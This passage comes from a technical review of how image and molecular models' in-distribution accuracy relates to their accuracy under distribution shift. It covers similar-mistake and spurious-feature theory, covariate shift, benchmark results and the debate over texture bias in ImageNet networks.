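The result depends on the measure of performance and on the training method. In one simulation, error on shifted data rose steadily with in-distribution error, but the same was not true of logistic loss, a common training objective. The proof covers a narrower class of shifts when training penalizes the absolute size of the weights instead of using a ridge penalty. LeJeune and colleagues also trained seven neural networks to separate even from odd handwritten digits and tested them on a harder set of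 digits. Their formula described six of the seven well, but they fitted its constants separately to each network, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

### Models that make similar mistakes

Theory can also predict an approximate line without assuming normal distributions or linear classifiers. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) made an early attempt by dividing the test images into easy and hard ones. If models' accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of their accuracy on the easy ones, their accuracies on two test sets with different proportions of each fall on a line. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replaced this assumption with one they could check, that models tend to make the same mistakes.

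If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 14% of examples. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of the pairs.

Suppose the share is zero and models A, B and C have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. Each model then gets right every example that a weaker model gets right, so the test examples fall into four groups. The table shows an invented moderate shift and a large shift that Mania and Sra use as a counterexample.

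| Models that answer correctly | ID data | Moderate shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| B and C only | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| C only | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| None | 20% | 29% | 10% |

After the moderate shift, the accuracies are 48%, 60% and 71%. A line through A and C passes within half a point of B, because the two middle groups grew by similar factors, 1.2 and 1.1. After the large shift, the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, so B is 20 points above the line through A and C. Similar mistakes therefore guarantee an approximate line only if the shift doesn't change the relative sizes of these groups too much.

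A limited shift alone doesn't guarantee that models stay close to the line either. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point. Mania and Sra show that a shift within these limits could leave B 16.3 points off the line if the three models made mistakes independently. If each model got everything right that the weaker models got right, B could be at most 5.5 points off.

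These conditions are sufficient for an approximate line but not necessary. On CIFAR-10.1, some rare patterns of right and wrong answers became more than twice as common, too large a change for a useful guarantee, yet the models' accuracies still followed a line. The argument doesn't explain why models make similar mistakes. It also gives no reason to prefer the probit scale. Two joined straight segments in raw percentages fitted the ImageNet models almost as well as a probit line, with an R-squared of 0.997 against 0.998.

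Among the in-distribution examples that only one of two models gets right, the stronger model gets more right than the weaker one. For the trend to invert, the shift must reverse this, so that the weaker model gets more of such examples right. This can happen if the stronger model owes its lead to a spurious feature.

### One core feature and one spurious feature

Suppose a classifier uses only two features. The core feature averages $+1$ in class $+1$ and $-1$ in class $-1$, and the spurious feature averages $+1.5$ and $-1.5$. Both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier gives the core feature a weight of $\cos t$ and the spurious feature a weight of $\sin t$, so a larger angle $t$ means more reliance on the spurious feature. Its accuracies are

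$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ID} &= \Phi(\cos t + 1.5\sin t)\\
\text{spurious feature removed} &= \Phi(\cos t)\\
\text{spurious feature reversed} &= \Phi(\cos t - 1.5\sin t)
\end{aligned}$$

After removal the spurious feature keeps only its noise, and after reversal its two class averages change places.

| Angle $t$ | ID accuracy | Spurious feature removed | Spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
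| 0° (core feature only) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 30° | 95% | 81% | 55% |
| 56.3° (highest ID accuracy) | 96% | 71% | 24% |
| 90° (spurious feature only) | 93% | 50% | 7% |

From 0° to 56.3°, ID accuracy rises while shifted accuracy falls, so both shifts invert the trend. Removal causes a smaller fall, but it changes the ranking without making the feature misleading, because the classifier at 56.3° gives most of its weight to a feature that is now noise.

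Including angles beyond 56.3° weakens the trend, because models with the same ID accuracy can then have very different shifted accuracies. For example, a classifier at 22.6° and the one that uses only the spurious feature both have an ID accuracy of 93%, but after removal their accuracies are 82% and 50%.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proved a similar result for models that predict a number. In the paper's setting, the spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and the shift changes the amount of noise. Adding such a feature to a model lowers its ID loss and, if the noise changes enough, raises its shifted loss.

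For example, suppose the target has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The best weight on the feature is 0.8, which gives an average squared error of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for always predicting 0. If the noise variance rises to 4, the error with that weight rises to 2.6, while always predicting 0 still gives 1.0. Salaudeen and colleagues derive more general conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features and the usual positive trend disappears.

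### The same shifts with different models

The models in the two-feature example differed only in how much they relied on the spurious feature. Now suppose that they all keep the same ratio of core to spurious weight but also give different amounts of weight to irrelevant features, which contain only noise. Extra noise divides the signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor on all three kinds of test data. On the probit scale, each shift therefore gives an exact straight line, with these slopes:

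$$\text{removal: } \frac{\cos t}{\cos t + 1.5\sin t} \qquad\qquad \text{reversal: } \frac{\cos t - 1.5\sin t}{\cos t + 1.5\sin t}$$

The table compares two such sets of models. In each set, the noisier model has half the signal-to-noise ratio of the other.

| Set of models | Irrelevant noise | ID accuracy | Spurious feature removed | Spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature dominates ($t$ = 15°) | High | 75% | 69% | 61% |
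| Core feature dominates ($t$ = 15°) | None | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Spurious feature dominates ($t$ = 56.3°) | High | 82% | 61% | 36% |
| Spurious feature dominates ($t$ = 56.3°) | None | 96% | 71% | 24% |

After removal, the model with higher ID accuracy in each set still has higher shifted accuracy. After reversal, this is true only where the core feature dominates, with a slope of 0.43. Where the spurious feature dominates, the slope is −0.38, and reducing the irrelevant noise makes the model's predictions match the spurious feature more consistently. At 33.7° the two features contribute equally, and after reversal every model scores 50% regardless of its ID accuracy.

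Linear classifiers trained on fewer examples usually have more random error in their weights, which acts like irrelevant noise. This may partly explain why changing the amount of CIFAR-10 training data moved models along a single line. Baek and colleagues study a closely related set of classifiers, each a mixture of the best possible classifier and random weights.

The trend therefore depends both on the shift and on how the models differ. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found the same in experiments with satellite images. They trained more than 400 networks on data with an artificial link between region and label, and measured shifted accuracy on data without that link. With clean training labels, shifted accuracy rose with ID accuracy. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5, shifted accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose among networks that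 had memorised every training label. Among those that had not, the trend was positive but weaker than with clean labels.

Their explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels. Each of these features has little influence, but a shift that pushes many of them in a harmful direction can change the answer. Suppose a classifier gives 100 irrelevant features weights of 0.05 each, and the shift moves each feature by 0.5 against its weight. The weighted sum changes by 2.5, which overturns any correct answer with a smaller margin.

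In Miller and colleagues' theorem, the direction of the shift is random, so such effects mostly cancel. Sanyal and colleagues assume that they add up, and argue that a slight tendency in the harmful direction is enough. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but also gave the model more wrong labels to memorise, which lowered shifted accuracy.

The choice of models can also hide an inverted trend. Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks on the Camelyon17 tumour slides for one to ten passes through the data. Within most networks, longer training slightly raised ID accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. When they pooled all ten networks and plotted only the models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible.

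## Does a change in the inputs alone preserve the line, however large it is?

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. This can still change which model is best, because most models are better at some inputs than at others.

### Two regions with fixed labels

Suppose two models label photographs taken by day and by night, and every photograph keeps its correct label. Model A is more accurate on the day photographs, and model B is more accurate on the night ones. The table gives their accuracy on each kind of photograph and on two mixtures.

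| Model | Day | Night | 90% day, 10% night | 30% day, 70% night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 94% | 71% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 90% | 87% |

If the first mixture is the ID data, a developer would choose A and get the worse model after the shift. B is more accurate than A when daytime photographs make up less than about 76% of the mixture.

For models to stay on a rising line, their accuracies in the two regions have to rise together. Suppose that, across a set of models, each extra point of daytime accuracy goes with $b$ extra points of night-time accuracy. Let $w$ be the share of daytime photographs in the ID data and $w'$ their share in the shifted data. Shifted accuracy is then an exact linear function of ID accuracy, with slope

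$$\frac{w' + (1 - w')\,b}{w + (1 - w)\,b}$$

If $b$ is positive, the slope is positive for any two mixtures. With $b = 1.5$, the slope is 1.29 when the share of day photographs falls from 90% to 30%, and 1.43 when it falls from 90% to zero. But for A and B, $b$ is about −3.1, because B is 8 points less accurate than A by day and 25 points more accurate at night. The slope from 90% to 30% day is then −3.2.

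A larger change in the mixture therefore reverses the trend only if models trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in the other. If accuracy at night is unrelated to accuracy by day, a larger change produces more scatter. With more than two regions, the trend may not be a straight line even if models rank in the same order in every region, as Mania and Sra's large-shift counterexample showed.

### What theory proves for regression

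Some sets of models stay on a line under covariate shifts of any size. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies models that predict a number from normally distributed inputs. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the shift changes only the covariance of the inputs.

Ordinary linear regression is the simplest case. With $n$ input features, $m$ training examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error, leaving out noise in the test targets, is

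$$\text{shifted error} = \frac{\sigma^2 n}{m - n - 1} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training inputs in direction $i$, and $r_i$ is the variance of the shifted inputs in that direction. The formula applies when $m$ exceeds $n + 1$. Without a shift, every ratio $r_i/\lambda_i$ is 1, so the first factor is the ID error. Models trained on different numbers of examples therefore lie, on average, on a line through the origin whose slope is the average of the ratios.

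Suppose half the directions have a training variance of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, and the shift swaps the two values. The slope is then 1.67. With values of 1.9 and 0.1, the slope is 9.5. The second shift does far more damage, but the models still fall on a line.

For their main result, Tripuraneni and colleagues study random-feature regression, which trains only the output weights of a network with one hidden layer and leaves the hidden layer's weights fixed at random values. They analyse the limit in which the numbers of input features, hidden units and training examples grow in proportion. If there are more hidden units than training examples and no ridge penalty, shifted error is an exact linear function of ID error as the number of hidden units varies, with a non-negative slope.

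They also predict whether the slope is above or below 1. They call a shift hard if the ratio $r_i/\lambda_i$ falls as $\lambda_i$ rises, which means the shifted data put more weight on directions that varied little in training. An easy shift does the opposite. If the overall variance of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. ImageNet classifiers fit this prediction qualitatively, with a slope above 1 on greyscale pictures and below 1 on the new pictures that annotators had selected most consistently.

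The theorem assumes that the models differ only in their number of hidden units. A and B have different strengths, so the theorem does not rule out the reversal in the example. It also assumes that the training inputs vary in every direction, which excludes shifts along entirely new directions. LeJeune and colleagues found that such shifts can add errors that higher ID accuracy cannot remove.

The line also bends when there are fewer hidden units than training examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues explain that very small models tend towards predicting at chance, which works about equally badly on both kinds of data. A small ridge penalty causes only slight departures from the line.

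Their analysis also shows that a single number cannot always describe the size of a covariate shift. They took four groups of directions with variances of 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and made two shifts by rearranging these variances among the groups in two ways. Which shift caused more error depended on the number of hidden units and their activation function.

### Why extrapolation flattens the trend

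A model interpolates when a test input lies among its training inputs and extrapolates when the input lies beyond them. If the training data include some photographs taken at night, a test set with a larger share of them mostly requires interpolation. If the training data include none, the model has to extrapolate, and in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on night photographs only if the same abilities help with both.

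Suppose three models choose among ten classes and have learned nothing useful about a new region of inputs, so they all score 10% there, which is chance. The table shows how their overall accuracy changes as the share of inputs from that region grows.

| Share of inputs from the new region | ID accuracy 70% | ID accuracy 80% | ID accuracy 90% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 1.0 |
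| 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The models keep their order until the last row, but the differences between them shrink. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy in the third row has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the measured order could easily be wrong.

Chemistry gives a real example of poor extrapolation. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict molecular properties and tested them on molecules with unusually high or low values. Many models identified these molecules as extreme but did not predict values beyond the training range. Pretraining on large collections of molecules lowered three models' ID error by 12% to 35% but hardly changed their average error on the extreme molecules. *BOOM* selected its test molecules by the value to be predicted, so the shift is not a pure covariate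 shift.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

Real image datasets show several patterns besides a rising line. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned nine network architectures, pretrained on ImageNet, on new tasks. They used 36 datasets in ten groups with shared classes, which gave 172 pairs of ID and shifted data. By varying the amount of data, the training settings and the number of layers trained, they produced more than 31,000 networks.

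They found four patterns:

- **Rising:** shifted accuracy increases with ID accuracy.
- **Vertical:** networks with nearly the same ID accuracy have very different shifted accuracies.
- **Horizontal:** ID accuracy varies, but every network has very low shifted accuracy.
- **No clear trend:** the points form a cloud.

The patterns depended mainly on the task. The table gives the average accuracies of one architecture, the vision transformer DeiT, on seven of the ten tasks.

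| Task | What changes | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Year of satellite image | 53% | 46% | Rising |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture, such as clip art or photograph | 87% | 66% | Rising |
| DomainNet | Style of picture, such as sketch or painting | 68% | 30% | Rising |
| PACS | Style of picture, such as cartoon or photograph | 97% | 67% | Rising or vertical |
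| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 98% | 84% | Vertical |
| SVIRO | Car in simulated pictures of back seats | 99% | 78% | Vertical |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 87% | 34% | Horizontal or no clear trend |

The size of the accuracy drop does not predict the trend between ID and shifted accuracy. DeiT lost 39 points on DomainNet, where almost all pairs gave a rising trend, and 20 on SVIRO, where nearly all gave a vertical one. Wenzel and colleagues plotted the correlation between ID and shifted error against the relative drop in accuracy and found no clear relationship.

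These results do not isolate covariate shift, because class proportions and other factors may also change in some of the tasks. The change of style itself probably doesn't affect the labels, since a sketch of a dog is still labeled as a dog. The study shows that a large drop in accuracy can accompany a strong trend. But the rank correlation between ID and shifted error averaged 0.49 over the tasks, much weaker than the 2021 results would suggest.

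Teney and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on the severity of the shift. In their ordering, mild shifts give a rising line, larger shifts a vertical line or a cloud, still larger ones a falling line, and extreme shifts a low horizontal line. They reason that larger shifts make more features misleading, but they describe the ordering as informal. If severity means the drop in accuracy, the accuracies in the table do not support the ordering, because Camelyon17, their example of a falling line, has a much smaller drop than DomainNet. The ordering is more plausible if severity means the number of useful features that become misleading, but that is much harder to measure.

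### Moving further from the training data

Studies of molecules allow a cleaner test, because researchers can split one dataset by chemical structure alone. A molecule's measured activity is the same on either side of the split, so the result is a covariate shift by construction.

In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) used ten such divisions on eight datasets to compare 14 models on tasks such as predicting whether a compound blocks an enzyme. Their main score was the probability that a model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one.

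One division kept molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold, together in either the training set or the test set. It was not much harder than a random division, despite its reputation as a hard test, and the correlation between ID and shifted scores was about 0.9. Other divisions grouped molecules into clusters by overall similarity and tested models on clusters absent from training. These included the hardest test, and the correlation for cluster-based divisions was only about 0.4. R-squared falls from about 0.81 to 0.16, so a change in the inputs alone can remove most of the relationship.

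Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, found a similar range across biological tasks. For each task, they trained 48 versions of a simple network and compared their rankings by ID loss and by shifted loss.

| Prediction task | Test data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption and fat solubility of molecules | Random, scaffold-based and deliberately mismatched divisions | 0.44 to 0.77 |
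| Response of cells to drugs | Drugs absent from training | 0.19 |
| Performance of an amylase enzyme | Variants with a shift in the position of mutations | 0.01 |
| Performance of proteins with changes in their core | Variants better than any in training | −0.10 |

These rows come from different tasks and data, so they can't be placed on a single scale of distance. Even so, the ranking held up on some harder tests. On the deliberately mismatched split for fat solubility, average error was clearly higher than on a random split, but the rank correlation was still 0.72.

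New chemistry can also be a small shift for a model. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of predictions for crystalline materials, four network designs had almost the same average error on ID materials (0.058 to 0.077) as on a test based on carbides (0.059 to 0.082). These averages imply a slope of about 1.2 and a correlation of about 0.97, although four designs are too few for a precise estimate. For chemical reactions, *ChemTorch* reports that four models ranked in the same order on several tests designed to go beyond the training data in different ways.

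Another result from materials science shows that models with similar ID errors can perform differently under shift. *Towards Computational Microscope of Chemical Order-Disorder via ML-Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation* (2026) compares ways of predicting the energy of different atomic arrangements. One neural network matched the two best methods on new arrangements of familiar compositions, but did worse than both on unseen compositions.

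### Whether a flat trend means that all the models fail

The last two rows of the biological table have correlations near zero for different reasons. On the amylase task, almost every network failed. In 18 of 20 repetitions, none of the networks that Nagarsekar and colleagues kept for the comparison had a lower squared error than always predicting the training average. Choosing a network by its ID loss could not help in those repetitions because none of the candidates was good.

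Failure can even create an inverted trend. Before the comparison, Nagarsekar and colleagues removed networks that gave almost the same answer for every protein. With those networks included, the amylase correlation was −0.75. Nearly constant predictions did badly on ID data but relatively well on the shifted data, where the other networks made confident errors. Selecting for low shifted loss would have favoured a network that could not tell good enzymes from bad ones.

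On the protein-core task, by contrast, the network with the lowest ID loss had an average shifted squared error of 22.9, compared with 20.6 for the best of the 48 networks. The best networks were typically four times as wide as those with the lowest ID loss and had a learning rate about twice as high, so the shift changed which kind of network worked best. It was not a pure covariate shift, because Nagarsekar and colleagues divided the proteins by measured performance.

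To distinguish these cases, researchers need to compare the models with a trivial prediction and with the best model in the set, because a flat line or a low correlation is not enough.

### How a narrow range hides a trend

R-squared can be low simply because the models have similar accuracies. A flatter slope lowers it in the same way. If $s$ is the slope, $V$ is the variance of the models' ID accuracies and $E$ is the variance of the scatter around the line, then

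$$R^2 = \frac{s^2 V}{s^2 V + E}$$

Suppose R-squared is 0.90 for a varied set of models. If the scatter stays the same but either the slope or the standard deviation of the models' ID accuracies shrinks to a fifth, R-squared falls to 0.26. We therefore can't tell from a low R-squared whether the shift weakened the trend or the models' ID accuracies were too similar for the trend to be visible.

Selecting models by ID accuracy often causes this problem. Teney and colleagues criticise a study that found no correlation among methods with ID accuracies of 98% to 99%. They compare this to looking at a thin vertical slice of the full plot. Such a slice can hide either a rising or a falling trend.

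The vertical patterns in the 172 pairs may partly reflect the same problem, since ID accuracy was close to 100% in most of them. Wenzel and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation. If the only problem were that the ID data were too easy to show which networks were better, the same networks should do best on every shifted dataset, but their order seemed largely random.

When results are averaged by architecture, higher ID accuracy still tends to go with higher shifted accuracy. On SVIRO, with training settings selected on ID data, DeiT had the highest average ID accuracy, at 98.6%, and DenseNet had the lowest, at 95.3%. Their shifted accuracies, averaged over 90 pairs of cars, were 78.1% and 72.6%. Across all nine architectures, the correlation between average ID and shifted accuracy is about 0.90, compared with about 0.78 on Terra Incognita. ID accuracy can thus help a developer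 choose an architecture for many new cars or camera locations, even when it is a poor guide to which trained network will do best in one of them.

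## What happens when a cue the models relied on disappears?

A photograph usually contains several cues to its class. An elephant has a distinctive outline and wrinkled grey skin, and it often stands on dry grass. A model trained on such photographs can use all of these cues, and cue removal takes away at least one of them.

### How much accuracy one cue can provide

Small patches of texture are enough for surprisingly high accuracy on ImageNet. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small patches and cannot use an object's overall shape (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). With patches only 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

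Backgrounds are informative too. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and covered up the objects. Networks trained on what remained were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the test photographs, a network trained on complete photographs needed the background to classify them correctly.

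### How the tests remove a cue

Geirhos and colleagues removed texture as a cue by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, most outlines survive, but the surface patterns no longer depend on the class. The top-five accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached 79.0%, so most of the pictures still contained enough information to classify them.

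Two other tests use pictures made by people. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which contains more than 50,000 sketches of the thousand ImageNet classes. The sketches lack the objects' natural texture and colour. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so models trained on it have seen few such pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.1% on photographs of these 200 classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R.

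For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs in which they randomised the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. For example, a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. They report a 40–45% drop in performance compared with other benchmarks. Not all of this drop comes from missing background cues, because an unusual viewpoint also changes how the object itself looks.

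Xiao and colleagues isolated the effect of the background by cutting out objects and pasting them onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. Because pasting can itself confuse a model, they also made a control set in which each new background came from another picture of the same class. ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on the control set and 76.3% with random backgrounds. Only the 6.0-point drop between the control set and the random backgrounds therefore reflects the lost background cue. For five networks trained on ImageNet, this gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) instead uses cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds as a control.

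Sketches and renditions have no such control set. They lack natural texture, but they also differ from the training photographs in other ways, so a low score doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the missing texture.

### Whether the line survived

On ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.95 for standard ImageNet models on the logit scale, which closely resembles the probit scale. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also broadly followed the usual trend, although some models trained on extra data were far above it, by up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R.

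The models furthest above the line were trained on a billion Instagram images or on 300 million images collected by Google. Other models with extra training data had effective robustness close to zero or negative. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains renditions, which ImageNet excludes. Taori and colleagues give the same caution about their own results. A model trained on many drawings may have learned to recognise drawings without becoming less dependent on texture in photographs, so the 29.1 points are weak evidence that more data reduces this dependence.

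Accuracy on the background-swap test also tends to rise with ImageNet accuracy, but there are exceptions. Among the five ImageNet networks, the least accurate scored 56.1% with random backgrounds and the most accurate scored 77.6%. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.2% and 77.6%, but they scored 67.8% and 76.3% with random backgrounds. EfficientNet-B0 had a background gap of 11.9 points, compared with 6.0 for ResNet-50.

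### Why a large drop can leave a tight line

Let $L$ be the accuracy a model loses under the shift, measured in probit units:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) - L$$

The average of $L$ determines how far accuracy falls, and the scatter depends on how much $L$ varies among models with the same ID accuracy. If every model loses 1.77 units, a model at 97% falls to 54%, one at 92% to 36% and one at 85% to 23%, but the three still lie exactly on a line.

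Suppose that the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4 probit units and that $L$ varies independently of ID accuracy. If $L$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, R-squared is 0.94. If its standard deviation is 0.4, R-squared is 0.50, although the average loss is the same.

Models that learn from the same photographs with similar training methods may well rely on texture to a similar degree, in which case they lose similar amounts of accuracy when it disappears. The earlier two-feature calculation gave an exact line after the spurious feature was removed when all models had the same ratio of core to spurious weight. If more accurate models also make better use of the missing cue, they lose more accuracy, which flattens the line without necessarily adding scatter.

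The results of Hendrycks and colleagues on ImageNet-R allow a rough check. The last column of the table converts each drop to probit units.

| Network | ID accuracy, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R accuracy | Loss in probit units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 92.1% | 36.1% | 1.77 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about ten times as many labelled images | 93.0% | 37.2% | 1.80 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% | 1.71 |
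| ResNet-50, trained with images in artistic styles | 91.1% | 41.5% | 1.56 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 1.49 |

DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through a deliberately disturbed image-processing network, and AugMix randomly combines simple changes to an image. The first three networks lose similar amounts of accuracy despite differing in size or amount of training data, while the last two, whose training disrupted texture, lose less.

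### Training models to rely less on the cue

This explanation can be tested directly by changing how much models rely on a cue and checking whether they leave the line relating in-distribution to shifted accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. The table includes the three trained with repainted images and the average of ten trained with newer general-purpose recipes. The stylised test uses 16 broad classes, so its scores are not comparable with those in the other columns.

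| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% | 37.1% |
| Repainted images only | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% | 90.9% |
| Repainted and ordinary images | 74.6% | 41.6% | 29.7% | 91.0% |
| Both, then ordinary images again | 76.7% | 38.9% | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| Ten newer recipes, average | 79.6% | 40.6% | 29.1% | 38.1% |

Training only on repainted images lowered ID accuracy by 16 points but raised accuracy on sketches by 6 points. This network is clearly off the usual trend, since another network in the study, trained by a different method without repainted images, had higher ID accuracy (68.9%) but scored only 20.5% on sketches. Further training the first network on ordinary photographs undid much of the change, lowering its accuracy on the stylised test from 91.0% to 45.0%.

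Training with repainted images also helped AlexNet, an older network. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports that AlexNet trained this way reached 17.6% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 10.3% and 12.0% for two ordinary versions.

The same networks stay close to the line when texture remains available. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 1.4 points for the ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images and 0.55 for the one trained on both repainted and original images. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Reducing reliance on texture helped when texture disappeared, but not when backgrounds and viewpoints changed.

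Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. It scored 17.3 points higher on the random-background test than the same network trained on ordinary photographs, but lower on the original photographs. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the original objects.

The trend can disappear when there is enough variety in training. Gavrikov and Keuper found no correlation across their 48 networks between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the stylised test. The newer training recipes raised average accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet and 5.0 on sketches, but by only 1.0 on stylised images.

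### The dispute over texture bias

Geirhos and colleagues argued that standard convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. To avoid the unfamiliar look of sketches, they made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted how often the answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape or the texture}}$$

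People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. Training on repainted images raised the network's shape bias to 81%.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to this test. The texture often includes colours and parts of outlines from the original object. It also covers the whole picture, background included, so the network receives more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. Finally, people answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

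Other work supports the first two objections. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows conflict images in which the supposed texture contains recognisable shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the conflicting texture from the background moved ordinary networks' scores towards shape about as much as stylised training had moved them on the original test. The networks had not changed, so a higher shape score does not necessarily mean that a network has learned more about shape.

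The score also ignores pictures on which the network's answer matches neither cue. Suppose one network matches the shape on 40 of 1,000 pictures and the texture on 160, while another matches the shape on 180 and the texture on 720. Both have a shape bias of 20%, although the first recognises one of the cues in only 200 pictures and the second in 900.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine texture, removed colour, or cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

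| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

They conclude that standard networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form of a wheel or an ear, and that modern training reduces this dependence. They also find that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture, and those for medical images rely more on colour.

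However, shuffling was the stronger treatment. By the study's own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape in a picture, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The fall to 28% therefore doesn't prove that local shape matters that much more than texture. Still, ResNet-50 could classify most of the pictures after smoothing removed much of their fine texture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recognises objects by texture alone.

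One experiment measures which cue a network follows when texture and shape disagree, and the other measures how well it uses shape when texture is weak. A network may follow texture when the two disagree yet still manage well with shape when texture is weak. The latter ability is more relevant to predicting accuracy after a cue disappears. Gavrikov and Keuper found that shape bias was a poor general predictor of shifted accuracy, and that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less shape bias.

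Burgert and colleagues' results also show that the trend can weaken when models differ in their reliance on a feature. Nine of their twelve networks were 92.9% to 95.4% accurate on the original pictures, but 26% to 71% accurate after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Original accuracy was almost useless for choosing among these nine, although the narrow range of original scores would hide some of any trend, especially as most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified confidently.

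### Vision-language models

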